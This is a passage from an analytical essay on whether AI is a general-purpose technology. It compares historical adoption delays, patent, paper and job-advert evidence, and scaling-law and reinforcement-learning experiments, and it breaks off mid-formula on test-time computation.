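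Computers improved about ten times as fast as steam engines, but their economic gains still took about a third as long to arrive. By the time steam engines had their largest economic effect, they used about a sixth as much coal for the same work as the engines before Watt's. Computers became 21% cheaper each year, which made them about 300 times cheaper in 1996 than in 1971. If economic gains arrived once a technology had improved by some fixed amount, computers should have delivered them within a decade.

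The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises later work by Crafts, attributes the delays to gradual improvement in the technology, gradual falls in equipment prices, and the time firms need to reorganise. Rapid progress in the core technology speeds up the first two but does much less to speed up reorganisation. This is probably why the delay for computers was still so long.

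Productivity statistics may also understate a technology's importance. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which raised the long-run rate of technological progress, rather than rapid short-run growth. He thinks AI could do the same if it makes research more productive. In that case, a few decades of modest growth would not show that AI was unimportant.

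### Improvement rates across 1,757 technologies

Steam, electricity and computing alone can't show whether general-purpose technologies improve faster than others, because that requires a comparison with other technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) offers a comparison by estimating yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which together cover 97% of the US patents in its data.

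Singh and colleagues began by sorting about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into technologies. The US patent office used two classification systems during most of that time, and the researchers treated each large overlap between a class in one and a class in the other as a technology. For example, about 20,000 patents fall in both the American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines.

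Nobody has measured the performance of most of these technologies over decades. Researchers have done so for 30 of them, however, and earlier work by Triulzi, Magee and others had tested which features of the patents best predicted those 30 rates. The best predictor was "centrality", and Singh and colleagues used it to estimate the rates of all the others. Each patent cites earlier ones, and the citations form a network. A patent is central if it often lies on the paths that connect other patents, as a busy junction does on a railway map. To allow for differences in citation habits, they compared each patent with its position in a thousand randomly reshuffled networks, then scored it from 0 to 1. The fitted formula, without a statistical correction factor, is

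yearly improvement = e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97)

A technology whose patents average 0.3 should improve by about 4.5% a year, one at 0.5 by about 16%, and one at 0.7 by about 54%, so the rate nearly doubles with each increase of 0.1.

The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for the management of computer networks. The average is 19.2%, but a few very fast technologies pull it up, and more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Some of the others are:

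| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Internal-combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Software for controlling combustion engines | 175.9% |

The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of how much research goes into it, explains only about 2% of the variation in how fast technologies improve. Singh and colleagues think the speed depends more on how much a technology can draw on advances elsewhere.

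The study did not measure how widely people use each technology, so it cannot directly test whether more widely used technologies improve faster. The individual cases suggest that they do not reliably do so. Nearly every industry uses both electric motors and semiconductors, but motors improve at less than half the average rate and semiconductors at more than twice the average rate. Engine-control software has one narrow purpose, yet its estimated rate of improvement is about twelve times that of the engines it controls.

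Centrality is closer to another part of the economists' definition, that a general-purpose technology stimulates invention in other fields. If central technologies improve faster, that is some evidence that general-purpose technologies do too. But the evidence comes only from the 30 technologies whose improvement rates researchers measured. Singh and colleagues calculated the other rates from centrality, so those rates can't show that central technologies improve faster.

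The estimates for software need particular caution. The twenty fastest-improving technologies all involve software, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. It is also unclear what it would mean for an engine-control program to improve by 176% every year.

Deep learning is also software, which may be a better reason to expect fast improvement than its wide range of uses. Singh and colleagues attribute software's rapid improvement partly to its modular design, which lets programmers change one part without disturbing the others. This explanation applies well to the programs that train neural networks, but less well to the trained networks, whose millions or billions of weights work together.

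### Hanson and McAfee on whether AI will be quicker

Robin Hanson argues from this history that AI will take decades to have a large economic effect. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares the current excitement with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Enthusiasts said then that the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. Economists who had studied steam, electricity and personal computers replied that firms would first have to reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the technology required. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right. The internet did have large effects, but much later than the enthusiasts promised.

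He also counts four booms in enthusiasm for automation since 1900, each accompanied by a stock market boom. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon. He worked as an AI researcher during the boom of the 1980s and says he believed the hype.

Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who studies how technology changes business, accepts that steam and electricity took decades but expects generative AI to be quicker, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. He makes this argument in *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* (McAfee, 2024), a summary of his report for Google. An account by MIT Sloan adds that earlier technologies needed new infrastructure, whereas most people already have a device that can reach a language model and do not need to learn a programming language to use one.

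Hanson quotes McAfee's statement and replies that adding economic value with AI takes far more than language and an internet connection. He says that many who have tried found it hard.

The historical cases support much of what McAfee says about obstacles. American factories could not rely on cheap electricity until large regional power networks replaced small local plants, mostly after 1914, and rural homes waited even longer. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought the main barrier to using personal computers at home was probably the effort of learning how. A chatbot that runs on a phone people already own avoids the wait for infrastructure and most of the effort of learning.

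But the longest delay in the factories came after owners had motors and knew how to run them. They waited years to rebuild their plants because the old buildings still worked. McAfee does not deny that this kind of change takes time, and he writes that the gains will grow as people devise complementary innovations. So he and Hanson disagree mainly about how long the reorganisation will take, which can't be settled by pointing to the internet or natural language.

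### Electricity, computing, the internet and AI on one clock

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare how quickly four technologies spread by counting years from each one's "first usable product": the Niagara power line in 1896, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in February 2019.

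By this reckoning, electricity took fourteen years to get from breakthrough to usable product, while computing and AI each took six. The breakthrough for AI is AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network that appeared in November 2012. Getting from the first product to a mass standard took about four years for both personal computers (the IBM PC) and AI (ChatGPT).

Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, 25% of American workers used a computer in their jobs. The share did not reach 46% until 1993, the sixteenth year. Internet use rose from 26% of workers in year five to 42% in year six. Seven years after GPT-2, 45% of workers used generative AI, so it has spread among workers about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. At home, generative AI and the internet reached around 40% within five or six years, while personal computers took 22 years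 to reach that level and electric service took 26.

This supports McAfee's prediction about speed of use, and the match with the internet is what we would expect from his explanation. It does not contradict Hanson, whose forecast was about growth and employment. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, just as a factory counted as electrified when it had one motor turning its old shafts.

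The comparison also depends on the starting dates. If we count from the release of ChatGPT rather than GPT-2, which few people outside AI research ever used, AI reached 45% of workers in less than four years, faster than the internet did. Counting from 1977 also makes computer adoption look faster, since businesses had been using mainframes since the 1950s.

### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

Economists disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Bekar and colleagues describe one camp that accepts only two or three since the Industrial Revolution and another with a much longer list. If steam, electricity and computing are the only cases, they provide very little evidence about a fourth. On the longer list they are three of about two dozen, and economists chose to study them partly because their effects were so large.

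The historian Alexander Field doubts that the category of general-purpose technology is useful at all. He points out that the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large economic effects, while the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and made little difference. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. Their answer preserves the definition, but it also shows how much judgement goes into deciding which technologies qualify. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the defining features to some degree.

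The delays also reflect hindsight, because the table includes only technologies that eventually produced a productivity surge. A forecaster who uses these cases to predict when AI will raise productivity is therefore assuming that AI will produce a surge too.

Historians also choose starting dates in hindsight, and the apparent trend in the three delays of 80, 40 and 25 years depends on those choices. Extending the trend might suggest that AI will take 12 to 15 years. But Jovanovic and Rousseau mention that a mainframe computer correctly predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Counted from that year, computing took about 44 years to raise productivity growth sharply, slightly longer than electricity, and the trend disappears. The forecast for AI also depends on the starting date. In November 2026, AlexNet was fourteen years old and ChatGPT was four, so AI's economic effects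 would be either due already or about a decade away.

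## Patents, papers and job advertisements

Historians classed steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies with about a century of hindsight. Several groups of economists have tried to recognise such a technology sooner, using job advertisements, scientific papers and patents from its early years. Deep learning, or the wider family of methods it belongs to, does well in most of these studies, though they differ a lot in what they count as improvement.

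### Job advertisements

A firm that wants to use a new technology usually has to hire someone who understands it, and it often advertises the job years before any patent appears. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) compared 21 emerging technologies using about 200 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. Machine learning covers methods that learn from data, and deep learning is the branch whose commercial use grew rapidly after 2012.

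The 21 technologies come from the "hype cycle", a chart of emerging technologies that the consultancy Gartner publishes. The comparison is fair because the list includes nanotechnology, 3D printing and blockchain, all of which researchers had also proposed as general-purpose technologies.

Goldfarb and colleagues calculated four numbers for each technology:

1. how evenly its advertisements are spread across industries, as a sign of wide use
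2. how many of the advertisements are for research jobs, as a sign of ongoing improvement
3. what share of them are for research jobs, as another sign of ongoing improvement
4. how evenly the research jobs are spread across industries, as a sign of follow-on invention by users

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It is 0 if every industry has the same share and 1 if a single industry has everything, so a low number means that a technology is widespread. Some of the results for 2019, with machine learning's 2010 figures for comparison, are:

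| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| 3D printing | 0.75 | 1,569 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| Blockchain | 0.77 | 524 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| CRISPR gene editing | 0.95 | 2,609 | 71.1% | 0.90 |
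| Machine learning in 2010 | 0.78 | 989 | 13.6% | 0.86 |

Machine learning ranked first on two of the four measures, fourth on research share and fifth on wide use. No other technology ranked near the top on all four. CRISPR, for example, has a very high share of research jobs, but those jobs are in only a few industries.

The ranking covers only 16 technologies, because Goldfarb and colleagues treated machine learning, data science, big data, data mining, business intelligence and natural language processing as a cluster. Employers often ask for these skills together. More than half of the 2019 advertisements that mention natural language processing also mention machine learning. Data science scores higher than machine learning on all four measures, which somewhat weakens the result as evidence about deep learning, since a lot of data science is ordinary statistics.

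Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the cluster is "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology. They can't make a stronger claim because nobody knows what score a technology has to reach to qualify. The closest benchmark in their data is telecommunications, which other researchers have classed as a general-purpose technology. Machine learning did better than telecommunications on three of the four measures, but telecommunications was a much older technology by then.

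The 2010 row shows that the same exercise done that year would have missed machine learning, because its few research jobs were concentrated in a small number of industries. Job advertisements seem to reveal a general-purpose technology only once it has begun to spread, so a low score for a younger technology, such as quantum computing, is weak evidence that it won't become one.

Research jobs are also a rather loose measure of improvement. Many biologists use microscopes without improving them, and a hospital that hires a researcher to apply machine learning may not advance machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat a large number of research jobs as necessary for ongoing improvement but not sufficient. They found that job advertisements helped predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after allowing for how many it already had. This result is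 useful, but it concerns the number of inventions and not how well they work.

More recent advertisements show demand for AI skills growing quickly but unevenly across sectors. Baily and colleagues cite figures from the data company Lightcast showing that 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7%.

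### Scientific papers

Cockburn and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research. They collected about 96,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2015 and used keywords to sort most of them into three fields: learning, robotics, and symbolic systems, which are programs that reason by manipulating symbols according to rules people wrote. They then counted how many papers in each field appeared outside computer science. For learning, the numbers were:

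| Subject | Learning papers, 2004–06 | Learning papers, 2013–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | +258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | +133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | +123% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | +45% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | +18% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | +13% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

Scientific publishing as a whole also expanded in this period, which may account for the smaller increases, such as the 20% growth in robotics papers in medicine, but can't easily explain the larger ones. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI papers were appearing outside computer science. Most of this shift came after 2009, around the time that deep networks began to do surprisingly well at recognising images.

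This is good evidence that the method is broad, though not that any single model is.

Patents shifted much less. Robotics still had more patents than learning did in 2014, and the US patent office had classified 71% of AI patents under computer hardware and software. The feedback loop would speed up improvement through knowledge flowing back from users to the core technology, but Cockburn and colleagues thought it was probably far too early to look for this.

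### Patents under four definitions of AI

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, tried again with US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. They had to decide which patents were about AI, and they compared four ways of doing so:

- **Keywords:** the patent contains a term such as "neural network" or "robot", from a list that Cockburn and colleagues drew up.
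- **Science:** the patent cites at least one AI research paper.
- **WIPO:** the patent fits a mixture of keywords and classification codes devised by the World Intellectual Property Organization.
- **USPTO:** a machine learning program built at the US patent office labels the patent as AI.

For each set of patents they then tested three features of a general-purpose technology. Growth is the yearly increase in the number of patents. Complementarity is the variety of technology classes that patent examiners assign to an AI patent. Generality is how widely other fields cite the patents, and its formula is

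generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of citations that comes from one field, leaving out citations from the patent's own field. Suppose a group of AI patents receives 100 citations from elsewhere: 40 from electronics, 30 from transport, 20 from chemistry and 10 from construction. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so generality is 0.70. If all 100 came from electronics, it would be 0, and if the four fields had 25 each, it would be 0.75.

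| Definition | Patents | Growth per year, 1990–2019 | Growth per year, 2010–19 | Generality | Fields citing the average patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 16% | 22% | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| Science | 178,004 | 15% | 11% | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 14% | 18% | 0.72 | 1.82 |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 13% | 12% | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| All US patents | | 5% | 8% | 0.82 | 1.27 |

AI patents grew faster than patents in general, although wireless communication patents grew even faster, at 21% a year. Patents as a whole score higher on generality than any of the AI sets, but this comparison is not very meaningful, because the pool of all patents includes everything from candles to engines and its citations come from all fields.

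The last column is a fairer comparison. It gives the number of other fields that cite the average patent, and AI leads, partly because AI patents are more likely to be cited at all. Among patents with at least one citation, AI patents are cited by an average of 2.3 to 2.7 other fields, and all patents by 2.4. AI patents also differ little from US patents overall in complementarity. Examiners place the average AI patent in 1.3 to 1.4 broad fields, and the average US patent in 1.4.

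The four definitions agree on only 1.36% of the patents. This slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because the keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded about 9%. Even so, only about one in six of the keyword patents counts as AI under all three of the other definitions. Patenting accelerated in the late 2010s under the keyword and WIPO definitions but slowed under the other two. Hötte and colleagues point out that someone who wanted AI to look like a strong general-purpose technology could get that result by searching for keywords.

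A report from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, found that "core" AI patents from 2000 to 2018 were more general than other patents. But the OECD chose the core patents by how many later AI patents cited them, and a patent with many citations has more chances to be cited in different fields.

Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, studied follow-on invention in robotics by sorting patents from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots, and robots with AI built in. Patents on traditional robots rose gradually, while patents on AI-enhanced robots took off in the early 2010s. The timing fits the idea that deep learning made new kinds of robot worth developing. In China, patents on core AI and on AI-enhanced robots moved together over the long run, but in the United States the link was weak. Faster growth in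 the number of patents per year may or may not mean that the robots were getting better at their work.

### Generative AI and what counts as improvement

These patent and paper data end by 2019, before ChatGPT, so they have little bearing on large language models. Two later reviews deal with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In the OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, published in June 2025, Calvino, Haerle and Liu conclude that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria, though they describe the evidence as early.

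The marketing news site PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* summarises their measurements. They measure breadth by counting patents in 21 areas of application. Software has the most, with 32,780, followed by life and medical sciences with 5,994. Banking and finance has 1,420. They measure follow-on invention by citations from later patents. They find that later patents cited more than 80% of generative AI patents within three years, and that citations to those published in 2018 came from 34 technology fields.

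They measure improvement by test scores and by the computing power used in training. GPT-4, for example, answered 85% of the reading questions correctly in an international test for school pupils, and that computing power grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Test scores are a reasonable measure, but computing power is an input. A developer who uses four times as much of it every year may get a much better model or only a slightly better one.

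Baily and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter definition. They do not count a higher benchmark score as improvement if the developer got it by buying more chips, because labour productivity rises only when people can do more for the same cost. They do count cheaper computation, richer data, and model designs that achieve more with the same training budget. More text is not necessarily richer data, since a developer who has used up Wikipedia and the scientific literature and moves on to social media posts gains many words but little information.

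Baily and colleagues illustrate the falling price of computation with two graphics chips, the type of processor that trains most neural networks. In 2007 a $349 chip could do 0.3 trillion operations a second, and in 2024 a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion. The price per operation fell by a factor of about 59, or about 21% a year (they give the logarithmic rate, 24%). Computers in general also became 21% cheaper a year between 1960 and 2000, so chips alone give no reason to expect AI to progress faster than earlier computing did. Progress in algorithms is a better reason to expect this. According to an estimate Baily and colleagues cite, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024, a fall of roughly 65% a year.

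Baily and colleagues list several follow-on inventions: assistants built into office and programming software, systems that connect language models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork or test computer code. They call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive", and expect generative AI to raise productivity noticeably. But they point out that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, already contribute to productivity growth, and that this contribution may be fading. If it is, generative AI would have to match that contribution just to keep productivity growth at its recent rate. A technology could therefore meet all three criteria without making the economy grow faster than before.

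### Hanson's citation test

Scientific papers might also show whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy, meaning that a few big discoveries account for most of it. If it is, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Robin Hanson proposed this test after an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2017 learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky was struck that it had discarded everything people knew about Go and become better, and had done so very quickly. He thought this counted heavily against Hanson's view that AI advances through many small steps. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed,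 though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky then asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

Hanson's answer relies on citations being spread similarly across fields. According to an article in *Science*, if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most fields fall on almost the same curve. Hanson suggested drawing this curve for recent machine learning papers. If a few papers receive a larger share of the citations there than in other fields, progress in machine learning is probably lumpier too. He expected little difference from other fields.

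The *Science* article itself suggests a problem with the test. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, because researchers cite what others have cited. If this habit produces the common curve, machine learning would fit the curve however large its discoveries were, and the test could hardly produce a result against Hanson. He considered a similar objection, that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. He thought this unlikely, but added that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

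Small discoveries can also add up to a sudden jump. One reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many improvements left the explosive yield at zero until together they took it to 22 kilotons. Citations would show that the contributions were small, but not that the result was abrupt. Citations are more relevant to Hanson's original concern, whether one team could leap far ahead of everyone else with a single discovery.

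The transformer design might qualify as Hanson's second earthquake. It appeared in the same year as AlphaGo Zero, and Baily and colleagues call it the seminal algorithmic innovation of modern generative AI. But much of what it made possible came from years of scaling afterwards.

### Patent counts and the speed of progress

Baily and colleagues also report an index of AI-related patents in the United States. It began to climb in 2018, soon rose by about 50%, and has stayed at that level since 2019. In that time OpenAI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and programmers began handing whole tasks to AI agents. The number of patents was therefore a poor guide to the speed of AI progress in this period.

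Part of the reason is that the US patent office takes about three years on average to grant a patent. Companies also keep some of their methods secret, and a developer doesn't need a new patent to train a larger model with the same methods. A patent count also gives a trivial invention the same weight as an important one. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the number of patents in a technology was a poor guide to how fast it improved.

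These records support the first step in the argument for rapid progress, that deep learning serves many purposes. They show inventors in fields as far apart as medicine and robotics building on it. To find out how fast the technology is improving, researchers have to test the models themselves.

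## Training experiments: one method across many tasks

Training experiments test the flexibility of deep learning more directly than data on patents or job advertisements can. Researchers train one kind of network on text, images, video or chess games, increase its size step by step, and record how its error changes. The curves of error against size look much alike, even in fields that have little else in common. It is harder to say how useful a lower error is in practice, or whether skill gained in one field helps in another.

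### Scaling laws for text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. Its error is high if it gave a low probability to the token that came next. The researchers also varied the amount of text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

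The error depended mostly on size, text and computing power. The network's shape hardly mattered: varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference. For a developer who divides computing power well between size and text, the law is nearly the same as the one for GPT-3's family of models:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L and C are again the error and the computing power, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power lowers the error by 11%, since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89. This relationship held over a hundred-millionfold range of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the upper end, though they pointed out that it has to flatten before the error reaches zero.

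As networks trained on web pages grew, they also got better at predicting other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia articles. Their errors on these were somewhat larger than on web pages, but the gap stayed about the same. So the improvement carried over to unfamiliar material, at least when it was text.

The experiments also seemed to show that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In line with this advice, most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

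*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 networks and found that a network's size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when the computing budget grows tenfold. The earlier researchers had judged short training runs by looking at networks partway through long ones. Because the training algorithm normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, those networks did worse than they would have on a schedule designed for the short run. This distorted the estimate of how fast size should grow.

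Hoffmann and colleagues then tried their own advice at full scale. They spent as much computing power as DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on a model a quarter the size with over four times as much text. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Their formula for the error is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so even an ideal network would make some errors. The second term is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the error that comes from having too little text. For Chinchilla, and for a model with ten times its computing power, the formula gives:

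| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0564 |
| Error from limited text | 0.1632 | 0.1182 |
| Total error | 1.9367 | 1.8646 |

The total falls by only about 4% because the floor does not move. The part above the floor falls by 29%, and a hundredfold increase would halve it. Under the 2020 law, the total falls further, by 11%, partly because that law has no floor.

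The formula puts Gopher's reducible error, the part above the floor, at about 0.30 and Chinchilla's at about 0.25. Dividing the same budget differently therefore removed nearly a fifth of the reducible error.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 data points and found that two of the published constants, the floor and the exponent for text, were significantly off. The shape of the curve is therefore more certain than the constants. With the refitted exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for text, ten times the computing power lowers the error above the floor by about a third.

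Hoffmann's result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. Some developers now deliberately train smaller networks on more tokens than the rule suggests, because a smaller network costs less to run each time somebody uses it.

### The same curve for images, video and mathematics

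Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether these results were specific to text. They turned about 100 million web images, roughly 100 hours of video, and computer-generated mathematics problems into sequences of tokens, and trained transformers to predict the next token. An image, for instance, became a list of colour values, and the network predicted each value from those before it. The networks for images, video and mathematics were essentially identical apart from the length of the sequences.

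Each kind of material followed a power law plus a floor. The exponents differed, and they determine how much of the error above the floor disappears with ten times the computing power:

| Material | Exponent | Fall in error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Images that follow a caption | 0.15 | 29% |
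| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% |

The 29% that Hoffmann's formula gives for text is in the middle of this range. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that deep learning is one flexible method, because the researchers changed so little between fields.

The evidence about any particular model is weaker. Each network learned one kind of material, apart from those that combined images with captions, and the images were tiny. The error also fell more slowly for sharper images, so the results for tiny ones may overstate how well the method works. In mathematics, larger networks did better on problems harder than those in their training, but only by as much as their results on problems of the usual difficulty would predict.

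Henighan and colleagues also found that the best network size grew with computing power at nearly the same rate in every field, with an exponent of about 0.7. That agreement may partly reflect shared methods, since several of the researchers had worked on the 2020 text study, and Hoffmann's group later estimated the exponent for text at about 0.5.

Later papers applied the formulas in other fields. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) fitted power laws to a network that generates a coarse image and then adds detail. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applied Hoffmann's curve-fitting method to networks that represent the quantum states of molecules.

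### Branwen's argument from GPT-3

Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. He had expected that by about 100 billion parameters, error would start to fall more slowly than the scaling formula predicted. GPT-3 was well past that size, with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but error was still falling roughly as predicted.

Branwen was struck by how simple the method was. GPT-3 used a network design from early 2018 and learned only by predicting the next token of raw internet text. Nobody had trained it to translate, unscramble anagrams or do arithmetic, yet it could do all of these to some degree after a user showed it a few examples in the prompt. Branwen calls this meta-learning, meaning that the network had learned how to pick up a new task without any change to its weights. He reasoned that if an outdated design could gain this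 ability mainly from size, better designs with a hundred or a thousand times the computing power would gain much more.

In Branwen's explanation of how predicting web text teaches a network to add, a large network contains many competing ways of making its predictions. Early in training it memorises sums, because a list of them is easy to store. But the internet contains more sums than the network can memorise, so eventually the easiest way to predict them is to work them out. If the network is too small or the text too limited, training ends before it learns to do this. Branwen saw a similar pattern in game-playing programs, where those trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

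This account was speculative, but researchers can test its implication that general skill should come from varied training as well as from size.

Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen wrote that the scaling curves had still not flattened, and he listed predictions that he has since annotated. By his own assessment, deep learning has largely taken over the analysis of tabular data, where older methods had long dominated. His prediction that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images designed to deceive them remains unproven. He also thought that even simpler networks might replace transformers. These are competitive in research but still inferior, and nobody uses them in practice, so scale has not made every design difference irrelevant.

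Branwen's most relevant prediction was that a larger version of Gato, a single DeepMind network that had learned many different tasks, would handle robots, computer code, conversation and games. After ChatGPT appeared, Google redirected DeepMind to work on a competing language model, and nobody built the larger version. Branwen therefore marks the prediction "unknown", though he sees some recent models that combine text, images and robot control as a return to the idea.

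### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

Pre-training teaches a network to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, it learns from the results of its own attempts. For a mathematics problem, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a score of 1 or 0.
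3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in the better solutions more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time, which is why developers do it after pre-training.

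Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for an hour) to find out how it scales. They trained mostly on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested the models on 1,000 they had held back. A power law fitted poorly. An S-shaped curve fitted well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

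Here R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, M is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, A was about 0.61 and B was about 2. With B at 2, a model has made 80% of its total gain at twice M and 99% at ten times M, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing.

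The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained, however. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who relied on short runs could choose the worse method.

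Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted results up to 100,000. When they trained one model on mathematics and code together, performance on each followed its own predictable curve.

### What the earlier training contributes

Khatri's experiments started with already trained models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, wanted to vary both pretraining and post-training. They used chess because doing this with large language models would be far too expensive. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on examples of considering several lines of play before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A network earned a reward only if every move of its solution was correct.

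A network's error after pre-training predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Networks with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. For networks with 20 million parameters, the best share of the training budget to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In mathematics, versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model that had more pre-training also improved faster and reached higher final scores.

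Gains from pre-training carried over into the second stage, so the second stage did not make pre-training obsolete. This gives some support to the view that progress will continue, though chess puzzles, unlike most work, have exact answers.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A developer can also use computing power after training, by letting the model write out intermediate steps or try several approaches before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model called s1, which solved more competition mathematics problems and more PhD-level science questions when it had more computation for each answer.

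Simple probability explains part of the gain. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

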